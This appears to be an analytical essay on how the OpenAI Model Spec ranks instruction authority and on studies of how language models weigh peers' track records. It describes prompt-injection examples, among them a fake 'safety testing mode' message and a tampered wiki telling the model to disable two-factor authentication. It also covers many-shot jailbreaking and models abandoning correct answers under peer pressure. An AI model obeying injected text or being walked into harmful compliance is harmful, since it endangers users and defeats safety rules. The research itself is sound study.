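Anthropic and OpenAI take rather different approaches in their published rules for the Claude and GPT models. Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026, which Fortune (2026) describes as a detailed account of what Claude is, how it should behave and which values it should have. Fortune also reports that Claude uses these principles during training to criticize and revise its own responses. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with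 OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic's approach leaves more room for judgment about how much a user's conduct should count, while OpenAI settles much of that in advance by ranking instructions.

OpenAI ranks root rules highest, and only the Model Spec can supply them. They are followed by system messages from OpenAI, instructions from application developers, instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which are weak defaults. Tool outputs, quoted text, attached files and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher instruction gives them some.

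An instruction's rank depends on the role attached to the message, which the application sets from outside the conversation. A user therefore doesn't gain rank by behaving well for fifty turns. Even a system message can't permit what a root rule forbids. In one of OpenAI's examples, a system message announces a "safety testing mode" and instructs the model to ignore all safety policies, but the model should still refuse the prohibited request.

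A user's history or other context can override a guideline, the lowest level in the ranking, without an explicit instruction. For example, the default against swearing gives way if the user wants a realistic pirate. Users have to override user-level defaults explicitly, and they cannot override root rules. This arrangement is roughly consistent with the threshold, since misjudging a user's tolerance for swearing does very little harm.

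OpenAI tells its models not to let their earlier replies influence how they interpret higher-ranking rules. In a long conversation, a model that has helped with nine steps of a project should not treat those replies as a precedent for the tenth.

OpenAI asks models to weigh trust and risk together when they handle files and tools. An instruction file for coding agents in the current project folder is likely to be more trustworthy than a stray text file in the downloads folder, and a model should not trust a random web page at all. The model should follow embedded instructions if the user clearly intended them and they carry little risk. If the user might have intended them but they could cause serious side effects, the model should ask first. These judgments depend mainly on where a file came from and who controls it, rather than on how often it has been right.

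A trustworthy source can also be compromised after the user has vouched for it. In an example from OpenAI, a user tells the model to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, but an attacker has since altered the page to include directions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. The model should point this out and ask the user to confirm before changing anything.

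Other AI agents don't gain authority by doing useful work. A reply that arrives as a tool output has no authority by default, whoever wrote it. When a model delegates work, it must make sure that its sub-agents, and any agents they use, stay within the limits the user agreed to and obey any order to stop.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec more than once since the 2025 edition and published a new edition on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz found the ranking fundamentally unchanged and noted a new warning against using delegation to get around a prohibition. The new edition also makes controlling side effects a user-level principle instead of a root rule, so users can now relax it, but only by saying so explicitly.

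The same edition has a new subsection on context, which explains how earlier conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz summarizes the advice as adapting to a user's history without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the details of the current request. That is sensible, though it doesn't specify how much adapting is too much. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and Cornelißen points out in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) that the only way to learn how closely they follow it is to test them in use.

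## The view that a good record earns too much trust

The most direct evidence for this view would be a model that answers a question correctly by itself but then gives up its answer because a source with a good record contradicts it. Two 2025 experiments produced many such cases. Both placed a model in a quiz with several invented peers, showed it some earlier rounds, and then had the peers give a wrong answer.

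### Correct answers lost to reliable peers

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduces BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice questions across 13 tasks, ranging from logic puzzles to spotting sarcasm. The model first answers each question alone. It then sees the question again with answers from six peers, who all choose the same wrong option. In one version, the prompt shows no earlier answers from the peers. In another, the Trust protocol, the prompt includes five earlier questions from the same task, which all six peers answered correctly.

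Weng and colleagues measured how often a model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. For the largest model in each of five families, the average rate was 23.5% with strangers and 31.3% with peers who had a perfect record. The rate rose from 24.4% to 37.9% for GPT-4o and from 14.7% to 44.4% for Llama 3 70B.

Gemma 2 27B and several smaller models did the opposite. The table lists all twelve models by their accuracy alone. The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

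| Model | Correct alone | Lost to strangers | Lost to peers with a perfect record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.2% | 83.1% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 52.9% | 95.1% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 35.3% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.4% | 61.1% | 54.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.4% | 60.9% | 51.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 62.4% | 39.7% | 28.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.1% | 9.2% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.6% | 14.7% | 44.4% |
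| GLM-4-Plus | 67.9% | 21.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 69.1% | 28.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 24.4% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74.1% | 10.0% | 15.3% |

The six models that did best alone all lost more answers when the peers had a record, and their average loss rose from 18.0% to 29.4%. The other six all lost fewer, and their average fell from 62.5% to 54.3%. Across all twelve, the average barely changed, from 40.3% without the record to 41.9% with it. The five-model average looks worse because four of its five models come from the stronger half.

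The history may have helped the weaker models by showing them how to do the task. In the sample prompts, each earlier round ends with the model's own correct answer, so the record also serves as five solved examples. If these examples helped, the stronger models had the same help and still lost more answers, which makes their result slightly more worrying.

Llama 3.1 70B, unusually, seems to have been inclined to disagree with strangers. Its accuracy was 64.1% alone, 73.7% when six strangers gave wrong answers, and 45.4% when six strangers gave right ones. When peers with a perfect record misled it, it still scored 70.5%, better than it did alone, so it is hard to say that it trusted them too much.

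If models were accumulating trust, a longer record should have had a larger effect. Llama 3 70B's losses rose from 33.9% after one correct round to 44.4% after five, but GPT-4o's barely changed, from 37.7% to 37.9%. Even for Llama 3 70B, about two thirds of the increase over strangers came with the first round. Under the uniform prior used earlier, the first correct answer adds 0.69 to the log-odds and the next four add a total of 1.10, so a model updating on each correct answer should have responded clearly to the later rounds too. GPT-4o may have trusted the peers far too readily after one correct answer, or it may have been reacting to the new layout of the prompt.

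### Peers that had always been wrong

BenchForm also has a reverse condition, the Doubt protocol, in which the six peers get all five earlier questions wrong and then give the right answer. The same five large models abandoned 47.2% of their originally correct answers, even though all six peers now gave those answers too.

The models' average accuracy was 69% when they answered alone and 80% when six unfamiliar peers gave the right answer. It dropped to 40% when six peers with a record of mistakes gave the right answer. Since the peers' current answer was correct in both cases, this suggests that the record itself can lower accuracy. Weng and colleagues conclude that models learn to doubt their peers more readily than to trust them.

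Some of this doubt was reasonable. Suppose a question has two choices and the model starts with a uniform prior on its peers' accuracy. If the peers have been wrong five times out of five, their endorsement of an answer should cut the odds on it to a sixth of what they were. A model that was less than 86% sure of that answer before the endorsement should therefore switch to the other one.

However, the models went further than that. In one task, the model picks which of two sentences has its adjectives in the right order. Llama 3.1 405B got 90% of these right alone and only 10% after the bad record, so it almost always chose the opposite of the peers' answer. A model that is right 90% of the time, and whose confidence is accurate, should be more than 86% sure of many of its answers and should keep those. Llama 3 70B solved 99% of a set of scheduling puzzles alone and 45% in the Doubt protocol.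 Even on a two-choice question, the peers' record should only have reduced the odds that its answer was right from 99 to 1 to about 16 to 1.

These calculations treat the six peers as one source, which seems fair for peers who made identical mistakes in every round. They show models overreacting to a bad record, so they only indirectly support the view that a good record earns too much trust.

### Peers that had agreed with the model

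In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) varied the peers' track record in steps. For their benchmark, KAIROS, they asked the model each question without peers present, then built a quiz around its answers. The quiz has three to six peers and a history of four rounds. The peers' past answers agree with the model's own in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of those rounds, a percentage the researchers call the trust level.

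On the new question, the peers may support or oppose the model's answer. If the model was right, opposing peers give the wrong option to which the model assigns either the highest or the lowest probability. If the model was wrong, they may give the right answer. The table shows how Qwen2.5 14B, the largest of the five models tested, responded at the two extremes.

| Situation | Outcome measured | 0% past agreement | 100% past agreement |
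|---|---|---|---|
| Model right, peers support it | Keeps right answer | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Model right, peers give a plausible wrong answer | Keeps right answer | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| Model right, peers give the least plausible answer | Keeps right answer | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Model wrong, peers give the right answer | Corrects itself | 67.1% | 72.5% |
| Model wrong, peers support its mistake | Corrects itself | 9.2% | 2.9% |

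Past agreement made the model follow its peers more in all five situations. This looks more like trust than the BenchForm result does, because confusion from a longer or busier prompt would not explain why the model also accepted more corrections.

The losses were larger than the gains. With full agreement, the model did 13.5 percentage points worse against a plausible wrong answer and 22.4 points worse against an implausible one, while it used helpful corrections only 5.4 points more often. But KAIROS has 3,000 test questions spread over five trust levels and three kinds of peer behavior, so each percentage is probably based on fewer than 150 questions. The gain in corrections may amount to about four questions, which could easily be chance. The 22-point loss is much harder to dismiss as chance, and Song and colleagues found the same general pattern in all the models they tested.

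There is also slight evidence that the model became less discerning. With no past agreement, it resisted the implausible answer a little better than the plausible one, but with full agreement this difference disappeared. A sensible reader needs more persuading to accept an unlikely answer, however good the source, so this would be a bad sign if it held up in a larger sample.

The main weakness of KAIROS is that it defines trust by a peer's agreement with the model rather than its accuracy. A peer that agrees in every round repeats the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Qwen2.5 14B was right about 64% of the time on its own, so a peer that always agreed with it would also be right about 64% of the time on average. The later version of the paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* (presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026), replaces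 "trust" with the more accurate term "rapport".

Still, agreement with the model's own answers is some evidence that its peers are accurate. Suppose the model assigns a 64% probability to each of its earlier answers on four-choice questions, starts from a uniform prior over the peers' accuracy, and assumes that they make their mistakes independently. After four agreements, the peers' next endorsement should multiply the odds that the endorsed answer is right by about 12. After four disagreements, it should multiply them by about 1. This tenfold difference would justify switching to the peers' answer much more often, so a fall of 13 or 22 points in how often the model keeps its own answer is not obviously too large.

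That inference could not have made the model more accurate in KAIROS. The procedure chooses the peers' behavior on the new question at random, whatever their trust level, so a peer that has always agreed with the model is no more likely to be right than one that never has. The model has no way to detect this. In BenchForm, the inference would make the model less accurate, because peers that were reliable earlier always answer the new question wrong and those that were unreliable always answer it right.

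The model's confidence also stayed roughly constant across trust levels while its answers changed. Song and colleagues take this to mean that past agreement affects the model's answers more than its confidence. If they are right, the model may be adopting its peers' answers without representing them as true.

### How many correct answers a careful model would lose

Neither study compares its losses with a Bayesian standard. A rough standard for BenchForm treats the six peers as one source. Under a uniform prior, five correct rounds give that source an expected reliability of 86%, so a model should generally switch to the peers' answer when it is less than 86% sure of its own.

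GPT-4o alone was right 72.3% of the time. If its confidence was accurate, it must have been less than 86% sure on many questions, and it should have followed the peers on all of them. Every switch away from a correct answer counts as a loss, even when following the peers was the right choice, so GPT-4o's loss of 37.9% may well have been too small.

Many of the lost answers were probably guesses. On Web of Lies, a task about whether a statement is true or false, GPT-4o scored 55.0% on its own, little better than chance. When previously reliable peers gave the wrong answer, it scored 6.4%. Someone who is guessing should still listen to a source that has been right five times in a row, even though doing so lowered the score here.

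A fairer test is a task the model almost never gets wrong. On the scheduling puzzles, GPT-4o scored 99.7% alone, 99.0% when strangers misled it and 91.7% when reliable peers did. If its confidence matched its accuracy, its odds of being right were more than 300 to 1, and giving the peers' answer a multiplier of 18 would have reduced them to about 18 to 1, so it should have kept nearly all of its answers. Llama 3 70B was similar, at 99.0%, 96.0% and 91.0%. These drops of about eight points are the best evidence of over-trust in BenchForm, but they are far smaller than the headline losses. On the same puzzles, reliable peers did not lower Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy, and they lowered GLM-4-Plus's by less than a point.

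Even this evidence depends on counting the peers as one source. If they had worked independently, a reader should multiply their contributions. Six strangers would have a combined multiplier of 729, and six peers with five right answers each would have one of about 34 million, so deferring would be correct even on the scheduling puzzles. BenchForm doesn't tell the model whether the peers worked independently, and a unanimous run of right answers is consistent with either.

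Nobody tells the model which of the earlier answers were right, but this makes less difference. If it gives its own answer a 70% chance of being right in each of five rounds and the peers agree every time, the multiplier is about 15 instead of 18, provided its mistakes and theirs are independent.

The models also had to answer without explaining their reasoning. When Weng and colleagues added a follow-up message asking the model to check its answer, GPT-4o's losses in the Trust protocol fell from 37.9% to 11.0%, and Llama 3 70B's fell from 44.4% to 22.8%. Much of the apparent trust was therefore easy to undo. But the message also told the model to prioritize its independent judgment, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from rechecking the answer. Qwen2 72B's losses rose from 30.5% to 45.0%, because it often dropped its own answer and joined the majority when it reconsidered.

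### The record or the number of peers

All six peers agree in BenchForm, so the model may be responding to their number as well as their record. In a variation that helps separate the two, Weng and colleagues set three peers who had always been right and now gave the wrong answer against three who had always been wrong and now gave the right one. A model that relied on the record would side with the first three, and the other three's disagreement should only make it more confident. GPT-4o's losses instead fell from 37.9% with six peers against it to 17.3% with three, which suggests that the number of peers who agreed influenced it more than their record did.

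Llama 3.1 405B's losses rose from 15.3% to 29.7% when a single peer that had always been wrong disagreed with the others and backed the right answer. Qwen2 72B's losses rose from about 30% to 40%. Weng and colleagues suggest that a lone dissenter can make conformity worse. A simpler explanation is that these models did use the record. The peer had always been wrong, so its support may have made them less likely to choose the right answer.

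The history could also affect the model's answers without the model judging its peers. In the sample prompts, the model's own recorded answer matches the peers' answer in every earlier round under the Trust protocol and differs from it in every earlier round under the Doubt protocol. A model that simply continued this pattern of agreement or disagreement would produce both main results. BenchForm's measure cannot rule this out, or even show that the model adopted the peers' answer, because it counts a change to any wrong option as a loss. A control prompt of the same length would help show whether the extra text was responsible.

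### Newer models

The models in BenchForm date from 2024 or earlier, and those in KAIROS have at most 14 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the Trust protocol or of KAIROS on models released in 2026.

The old percentages are unlikely to hold for current models. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) tested 22 models with wrong answers attributed to an authority in the relevant field. GPT-4 followed the authority 80% of the time and GPT-5 only 4%. The authority had no track record in the conversation, so the test measures how much models defer to claimed expertise.

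Models also now seem fairly resistant to strangers who all give the same wrong answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download) a question and the same wrong answer from seven peers. On average, the models switched from their own answer to the peers' answer 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when they could reason first. Llama 3.2 3B had the highest rate, 40.8%, and most models were well below that.

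A record can have a large effect even on a model that rarely follows strangers. In BenchForm, Llama 3 70B lost only 14.7% of its correct answers to strangers, but that rate rose more than any other model's once the peers had a record. Soffer and colleagues found that even very little information about peers can matter. A model told that it belonged to Group Blue followed wrong answers from Group Blue 16.4% of the time and from Group Green 4.2% of the time, although the groups meant nothing. An experiment that gives peers a good record may likewise make them seem like members of the model's own group, particularly if they have agreed with it in every round.

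Two other recent experiments each have a feature that BenchForm lacks. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) removes group pressure by using individual fictional informants, and it gives them controlled accuracy records while keeping the claim the same. But its claims are rival natural and spiritual explanations with no correct answer in the task, so it cannot show a record leading a model into error. Guo and colleagues compare models with a Bayesian benchmark, but they state a predictor's accuracy instead of giving its record. Both of their small models moved substantially towards the predictor's answer even when told that it was right 0% of the time. That is plainly too much influence, but a good record cannot be the cause. When Zhou and colleagues gave peers a record in their flip test, they concluded that models made too little use of it.

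## The view that models make poor use of records

To use a track record well, a model has to work out which source did better and give that finding the right weight. A model that fails at either step will follow bad sources too often and good ones too rarely. An observer who sees only the wrong answers it adopts could mistake this for excess trust.

### Small models that ignored the record

In the clearest case, Zhou and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, on mathematics and coding questions, rewarding only a correct final answer. Each prompt included five earlier rounds in which one peer was always right and another was always wrong, so a model could have scored 100% by identifying the reliable peer and copying it.

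The flip test swaps the peers' current answers, so the accuracy of a model that relied on their track records would fall sharply. When the peers showed their reasoning on the current question, the trained Qwen model's accuracy in mathematics fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. When they gave answers without reasoning, it fell from 73.0% to 62.2%. Across both models, both subjects and both formats, the flip changed accuracy by between −10.8 and +8.2 points.

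Zhou and colleagues also ran an all-wrong test, in which both peers get the current question wrong. Qwen's score of 86.5% fell to 48.7%, and its score of 73.0% fell to 5.4%. The same model scored 64.9% when trained and tested without peers, so it must have adopted wrong answers to many questions it could have solved. The flip test shows that the peers' good record had little to do with this, though an experimenter who ran only the all-wrong test might have blamed the record.

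By the uniform-prior standard, ignoring the record was a serious error. If one peer has given five right answers and the other five wrong ones, and exactly one of them is right this time, the odds favor the first peer by 36 to 1. A visible derivation might outweigh those odds, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one, but a number given without a derivation rarely would.

Training probably encouraged the habit of choosing between the two peers' answers, because on every training question one of the two peers was right.

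The prompt also didn't mark the earlier answers right or wrong, so the model had to solve the earlier problems itself to find out which peers were reliable. Before training, Qwen solved only 51.4% of the mathematics questions. Solving one or two of the five earlier problems would usually have been enough to tell the peers apart, but the prompt included no instruction to solve them.

The samples are also tiny. The mathematics percentages fit a test of 37 questions, so the fall from 86.5% to 81.1% would mean two fewer right answers. The fall from 73.0% to 5.4% would be from 27 right answers to two, which is much too large to be chance.

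### Knowing which source is better

Larger models can identify the source with the better record and still make almost no use of that record when choosing. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters identified the source with the better history 99–100% of the time, but swapping the two sources' histories moved their final choices by only 0 to 4.0 percentage points. For Qwen3.5 27B, the effect was 0.67 points overall and 0.68 points when the model had correctly identified the better source both times it was asked.

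An inability to read the record cannot explain this, because other models that recognized the better source about as well showed much larger effects. Models can mishandle even a plainly stated score. The two models that Guo and colleagues tested moved further towards a source described as right 1% of the time than towards one described as right 5% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues got models to use the record by having them summarize how reliable each peer had been before seeing the current question. The model then sees the question and the peers' answers, with its summary in place of the history. Without extra training or new information about the peers, this raised Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on coding questions from 50.0% to 75.7% when the peers gave bare answers.

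They then tried the two steps on larger models with four peers, one always right and three always wrong. These models named the reliable peer at least 85% of the time. The table shows the models' accuracy on 90 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, when the peers gave only their answers and the models wrote their summaries freely.

| Model | Alone | Reliable peer still right | Reliable peer now wrong |
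|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 96.7% | 46.7% |

On GPQA, a harder science exam, Gemini's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 35.0% (from 39 to 14 correct answers out of 40) when its summary only named the most trustworthy peer.

Following the peer was reasonable for Gemini on MMLU-Pro, even though its 50-point fall looks like over-trust. Compared with working alone, following the peer raised Gemini's score by about 11 points when the peer was right and lowered it by 39 when the peer was wrong. It therefore helped on balance as long as the peer was right more than 78% of the time, and five right answers out of five justify an estimate of 86%. For DeepSeek the break-even point was 70%. These are rough figures from a small test, but they show that a model can do very badly on a flip test while following a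 sensible policy. GPT-5-mini resisted the bad advice far better but gained less from the good advice.

However, the record did make Gemini more vulnerable. When all four peers were wrong on GPQA, it scored 72.5% with no history and 35.0% when its summary named a trusted peer. The summary gave only the peer's name, not the length or quality of its record, so Gemini could not weigh that record properly in the second step. Adding the model's own separate attempt at the question raised the score to 55.0%.

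Zhou and colleagues do not report a flip test in which these larger models saw the history and the question together. Their results therefore show that these models can follow a record when made to summarize it, but not whether they would neglect it otherwise.

### Records with the answers marked

In BenchForm, as in these tests, models had to judge for themselves whether the earlier answers were correct. They do considerably better when told whether each claim was true.

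In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) had models play a game with two urns of colored chips. A reporter drew a chip and announced its color, truthfully 80% of the time. The model wasn't told that figure and had to estimate the reporter's reliability. In one version, the same reporter returned for twelve rounds. After each round, the model saw whether the report was true and received a score for the accuracy of its estimate.

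GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two OpenAI models tested, started at 0.51 and rose to 0.76. It learned at almost exactly the right speed. With a uniform prior, the correct estimate after eleven reports, 80% of them true, is about 0.75 rather than 0.8.

The record also corrected some poor starting assumptions. In single-round games, Luna at high reasoning effort treated the report as worthless 46% of the time when the prompt described the reporter as Black and 9% when it described the reporter as white. In the repeated games where the truth was revealed, the racial gap in trust fell below 0.02 by the last rounds in at least four of the five configurations tested.

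Luna learned nothing about reliability when Arnold and colleagues didn't tell it which reports were true. When they scored its estimates, it stayed at 0.5 for all twelve rounds. When they didn't score them, it assumed a reliability of about 0.81 and almost never revised it. This is a much milder failing than ignoring a record that shows which reports were true, because the reports alone gave Luna little evidence.

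The urn game is an easy test in one respect, because the model is asked directly for the source's reliability and told to use Bayes' rule. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* instead asked six models to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely new claims were to be true. Each prompt included a twenty-week log of river forecasts and their outcomes in an invented village, where one forecaster had been right in 18 weeks and the other in 10. One forecaster or the other endorsed each new claim.

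With a uniform prior, the better forecaster's estimated reliability is 86% and the worse one's is 50%. If a river forecast is otherwise a toss-up, the better forecaster's word should therefore raise its probability by about 36 percentage points more than the worse one's. The table shows the actual difference for new forecasts and two other kinds of claim.

| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes of village events | Spiritual causes of the same events |
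|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Qwen3.5 27B used the record more than any other model here, although swapping histories barely changed its choices in *What Counts as Evidence?*. So the model doesn't always neglect track records. It may have helped that the outcomes were printed next to the forecasts and that there was little else to judge the forecasts by.

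GPT-5 and Llama gave the record too little weight on new forecasts. GPT-5 may have miscounted. When asked how many weeks the better forecaster had been right, it answered 14.25 on average instead of 18. If it counted the other forecaster's record correctly, this error would justify a gap of about 19 points between the two forecasters, which is the gap it showed. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might well count better with more.

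### Carrying a record into another subject

The other two columns cover claims on which neither forecaster had a record. There were eight pairs of these, each with a natural claim (for example, that the village's summer fever starts in the goat pens) and a spiritual counterpart (that the spirits of the burial ground send it).

Some transfer to natural causes is reasonable, since a person who watches the river closely may notice other things too. If there is an even chance that the skill carries over, the better forecaster's expected reliability on these claims is about 68%, and his word should count for about 18 points more than the other man's. Qwen's 18.2 is consistent with that. DeepSeek's 30.3 would require the skill to carry over almost completely, and it's hard to see why someone good at forecasting river levels would be that much more reliable about why a family's hens have stopped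 laying. Llama, by contrast, applied the record almost entirely to forecasts.

None of the models applied the record much to claims about spiritual causes. They rated these claims 7 or lower when nobody endorsed them, so the record could have little effect. In a second version, the prompt cast the model as a lifelong villager in a place where spirits exist. This raised the unendorsed ratings to between 26 and 63, but of the five models that had applied the record to natural causes, all except Qwen still applied it less to spiritual ones.

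When the forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, every model also gave his record less weight on natural causes, by roughly 5 to 18 points, even though the log was identical. GPT-5 then slightly favored the worse forecaster. An odd explanation doesn't make twenty weeks of results weaker evidence, though it is a fair reason to doubt how far his skill extends.

In a further test, DeepSeek rated claims about God and the afterlife 31.5 points higher when they came from the better river forecaster. The test used six claims, with one response to each prompt, but a gap that large is very hard to defend. Here, misusing the record and over-trusting the source are the same error, because the model read the log adequately and then applied it to claims it had no bearing on.

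### Paying to check a teammate

Unlike a quiz, the game in *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) makes a model pay to check its peers, and misplaced trust can be fatal. Four agents each hold one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes when an agent submits the correct four-part password. An agent can spend one of its four coins to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it independently. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, and if nobody submits one in a round, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three of the agents run the model under test, and the fourth is a script whose accuracy Chen controls.

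Some models are much more cautious than others to begin with, so Chen compared each one with a copy that had no memory of earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory | Teammate always right | Teammate wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
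| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

The first four models checked a teammate that had always been reliable roughly 60–85% less often than one with no track record. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the reliable teammate only 8% less often.

The four models clearly used their memory of earlier games. It is harder to say how much of this was trust in the scripted teammate, because the totals include checks on everybody. An agent that had learned its whole team could escape in a single round would also check less. There were only five runs per model with the reliable teammate and ten for each pattern of failures. Chen also gives conflicting accounts of whether the drop for GPT-5.4 mini is statistically significant.

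### Slow recovery after a failure

The last column covers the ten games after the teammate made a mistake in the first game, before it had any record. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as its memoryless copy. Opus and GPT-5.1 checked less than their memoryless copies, but more than they did with a teammate that was always right. Sonnet checked no more than it did with a teammate that was always right. Chen found that checking fell as the teammate kept getting things right, but more slowly than it did with a teammate that was always right, and for most models it never fell as low within the eleven games.

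Slow recovery is not necessarily a mistake. Under the uniform prior, too, a source needs many right answers to make up for one error. The agents also had to infer the error from a conflict between teammates or from the death of an agent that submitted a wrong password.

After one failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the teammate responsible, up from 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved similarly. Opus and Sonnet spread their checks over the whole team much as before, so most of their checks still went to teammates that had done nothing wrong.

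The timing of failures mattered in a way that is hard to justify. Chen had the teammate fail twice, either in games one and two or in games one and five. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at that teammate after the consecutive failures but 24% after the separate ones, no more than after a single failure. For Opus the figures were 53% and 37%. Neither model's total number of checks changed much between the two schedules.

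A simple count of failures would treat both schedules alike. A reader who gave recent games more weight would be more suspicious after the separate failures, because the second one came later. Both models were instead more suspicious after two failures in a row. Chen suggests that they carry a record forward as a compressed story, in which two failures in a row make a teammate "unreliable" but two separate ones don't lead to a clear judgment. Part of the gap for Opus could come from the averaging, which includes three games played before the second separate failure. That can't explain the gap for Sonnet, whose figure after two separate failures was as low as after one.

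Models reacted differently to failures that followed a good record. When the teammate failed in games four and five, after three good games, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were still more focused on it at the end of the run than if it had failed at the start. Opus was less focused on it, which may mean the good start partly protected the teammate's reputation.

### The price of too little trust

Agents that refused to trust anyone did very badly in this game. Over the runs with failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.6 checks per game and survived 44% of the time, while GPT-5.1 made 1.9 checks and survived 84% of the time. Wrong passwords caused 1% of Gemini's deaths, and the other 99% happened because nobody had submitted a password. Even with a teammate that was always right, Gemini's agents finished with an average of 0.86 coins, compared with 3.80 for GPT-5.1.

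The game's rules rewarded trust unusually well, since the arithmetic was easy and hesitation could be fatal. Chen also doesn't calculate how much checking would have been best, so the game can't show whether GPT-5.1 checked too little. Chu and Huang can answer that kind of question because they calculate the best course of action for each of their 324 scenarios.

The best of the seven models, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose optimally at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios. The others did so in 56.5% to 81.5%. Much of the shortfall came from needless testing. In 74 scenarios the model could pay to test one of two partners before starting work, and in 32 of these the best choice was not to test. Claude Sonnet 5 tested anyway in 29 of the 32 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26, while Sol never did. The other models made 108 needless tests between them, and 61 of those could not have reduced later costs because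 no result would have led to a better decision.

In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by 0.046. Six of the seven models bought it.

These errors show poor judgment about when more information is worth having. They are weaker evidence of how models use a record, since the model made this choice before it had seen the partners do anything. The models did better once they had feedback. In those 74 scenarios, the error rate across all models fell from 28.2% at the first stage to 10.1% at the second and 4.2% at the third.

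Some models also missed chances to build a record at little extra cost. In 15 scenarios, the best first move cost slightly more but revealed how good a partner was. When choosing between two advisers' routes, for example, reserving both was cheaper for that round, but relying on one would show whether that adviser's route worked. Sonnet made the best first move in one of the 15 scenarios and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. Yet when Chu and Huang offered an audit in seven matching scenarios, Sonnet bought it every time. Sonnet seems to have overlooked the same kind of information when ordinary work would provide it.

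Better beliefs did not reliably lead to better choices either. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities that the record implied. In decisions with identical histories, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones.

The 36 paired histories are the most direct test of whether these models respond to a record. Each pair keeps the model's earlier actions the same and changes either what the partner did or the rules behind it. The best next action differs between the two versions in 31 pairs and stays the same in the other five, for instance because the partner's extra failure was on an unrelated kind of job. Across all seven models, the choice changed or stayed the same as it should have in 244 of 252 cases. Both choices were optimal in 224 of those cases. In the other 20, the model changed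 its choice when it should have but still picked at least one wrong action. These models therefore very rarely ignored the evidence, at least when the prompt spelled out the rules.

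## The view that models continue a pattern and do not trust a source

Language models learn mainly by predicting what comes next in a text, and this alone could make a model more compliant as a conversation goes on. If nine exchanges in a row end with the assistant doing what the user asked, the tenth will most likely end the same way. A model that continued this pattern would seem to trust the user more and more without estimating anything about the user.

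Many-shot jailbreaking is the best-documented case of a model being carried along in this way.

### An assistant that misbehaves

Anthropic's researchers filled prompts with invented dialogues in which an assistant fulfilled a user's harmful requests. Claude 2.0, released in 2023, did not comply with such requests after five examples but complied consistently after 256. About 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B answer yes-or-no questions about personality as a malevolent character would.

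These examples show an assistant misbehaving rather than a source building a good record, so the result does not show that harmless turns make a model more compliant.

The user's record in these dialogues is terrible. In the invented figures used earlier, each dangerous request multiplies the odds that the user is malicious by 50. Two such requests would raise the probability of malice from 1 in 1,000 to 71%, and three would raise it to 99%. Yet the models became more compliant as the number of requests increased.

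The speaker's identity also seemed to matter little. In one test, the researchers swapped the two speakers' labels, so that the "user" gave the bad replies. This changed how likely the model was to misbehave at first, but each further example had about the same effect as with the original labels.

### The power law

The probability of a harmful reply rose with the number of examples along a predictable curve called a power law:

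average of −log P = C × n^(−α) + K

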